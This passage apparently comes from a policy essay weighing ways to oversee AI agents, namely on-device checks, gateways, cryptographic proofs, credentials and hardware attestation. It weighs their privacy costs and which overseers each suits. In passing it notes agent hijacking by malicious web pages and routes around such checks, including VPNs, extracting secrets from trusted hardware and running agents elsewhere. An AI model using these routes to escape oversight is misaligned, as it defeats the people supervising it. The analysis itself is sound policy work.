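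This objection is decisive against relying on local enforcement to stop deliberate attackers, but much weaker against using it for everyone else. A check on the device can stop an honest user's agent after a malicious web page hijacks it, or keep it from deleting files by mistake. Agent identifiers can't be relied on to stop deliberate attackers either, and they expose far more about the people who comply than local checks do.

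Grubbs and colleagues deliberately do not try to stop people from evading their system with a VPN or Tor, because they think that blocking every way around a network's rules would turn filtering into censorship. A school might accept this evasion, but a government looking for agents that attack hospitals would not, so it would still need evidence from the hospitals' own systems.

### Checks that grow

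In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Fourteen security and cryptography experts, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, responded in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that scanning on the device gives governments access to private data that encryption would otherwise protect. Once the scanner is on every phone, a government can demand that it look for something else, such as political material, and the phone's owner may have no way of knowing. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

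A scanner for agents could expand in the same way. A rule against requests for help with cyberattacks might grow to cover requests about protests or, in some countries, abortion. The scanner would read the man's request itself, which is more revealing than a list of sites.

The danger depends mainly on whether the scanner reports what it finds. If it can only block an action and tell the user why, a wider list would restrict people but would not identify them to anyone. If it sends matches to a company or the police, every addition to the list creates a new kind of surveillance. Publishing the list would also make changes easier to spot, and in the basic zero-knowledge system the user's device has to know the rules. But a software update could later add reporting, so these protections last only as long as the law and the manufacturer support them.

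### Hardware that vouches for the software

An overseer who cannot trust the user might be able to rely on the device's hardware instead, through a method called attestation. A chip in the device records which software is running and signs that record with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. A website could then admit only devices whose signed records show that they are running an approved check. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and research funders to invest in more robust attestation for agents while they run.

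This would make the check harder to remove, but it would let the companies that make chips and operating systems decide which software counts as approved. People with old computers or unusual systems could lose access to ordinary services. Google met these objections in 2023 when it proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. It dropped the proposal that year after strong criticism.

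Accepting several manufacturers would spread the power a little, and cryptography can hide which device signed. Neither would help someone whose software no manufacturer approves.

Attestation is also less certain than it sounds. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues decided not to use trusted hardware because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from it, for example by measuring its power consumption. An attacker who has the device also has plenty of time to try. Even a perfectly secure chip can show only that one device is running the check, and the user may have an agent on another computer.

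### Which overseers could rely on it

| Form | Employer | Website | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the device | Yes, on laptops it manages | Only with attestation | For safety rules that most people will follow, not for catching criminals |
| Gateway | Yes, for traffic in the office | No, because it cannot check a visitor's gateway | It could require gateways in schools or hospitals, but not easily in homes |
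| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for simple rules such as a list of blocked sites | Possibly, for limits that a trusted program records | For routine audits, not for investigating an attack |
| Unlinkable credential | Rarely, because it usually wants to know which employee is responsible | Yes, for limiting abuse | No, if it wants to trace a user |

Employers control both the devices and the network, which gives them the most ways to enforce rules and therefore the weakest case for collecting detailed traffic data. An employer worried about staff sending customer data to unapproved agents can block those agents on its laptops without learning which sites anyone's agent visits.

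Websites could get most of what they need from unlinkable credentials, particularly if their main problem is too many requests. A clinic doesn't need to know who is reading its public information pages, for example, but a shop that handles payments already knows its customer and gains little from anonymity.

A state is the hardest to satisfy with local checks. The checks can make ordinary agents safer, but after an attack the state will want to know who was responsible, and those people are the least likely to have run them. Records from the victim and from the AI company, if one was involved, would help more. Investigators could request these records for a particular attack without collecting everyone's traffic in advance.
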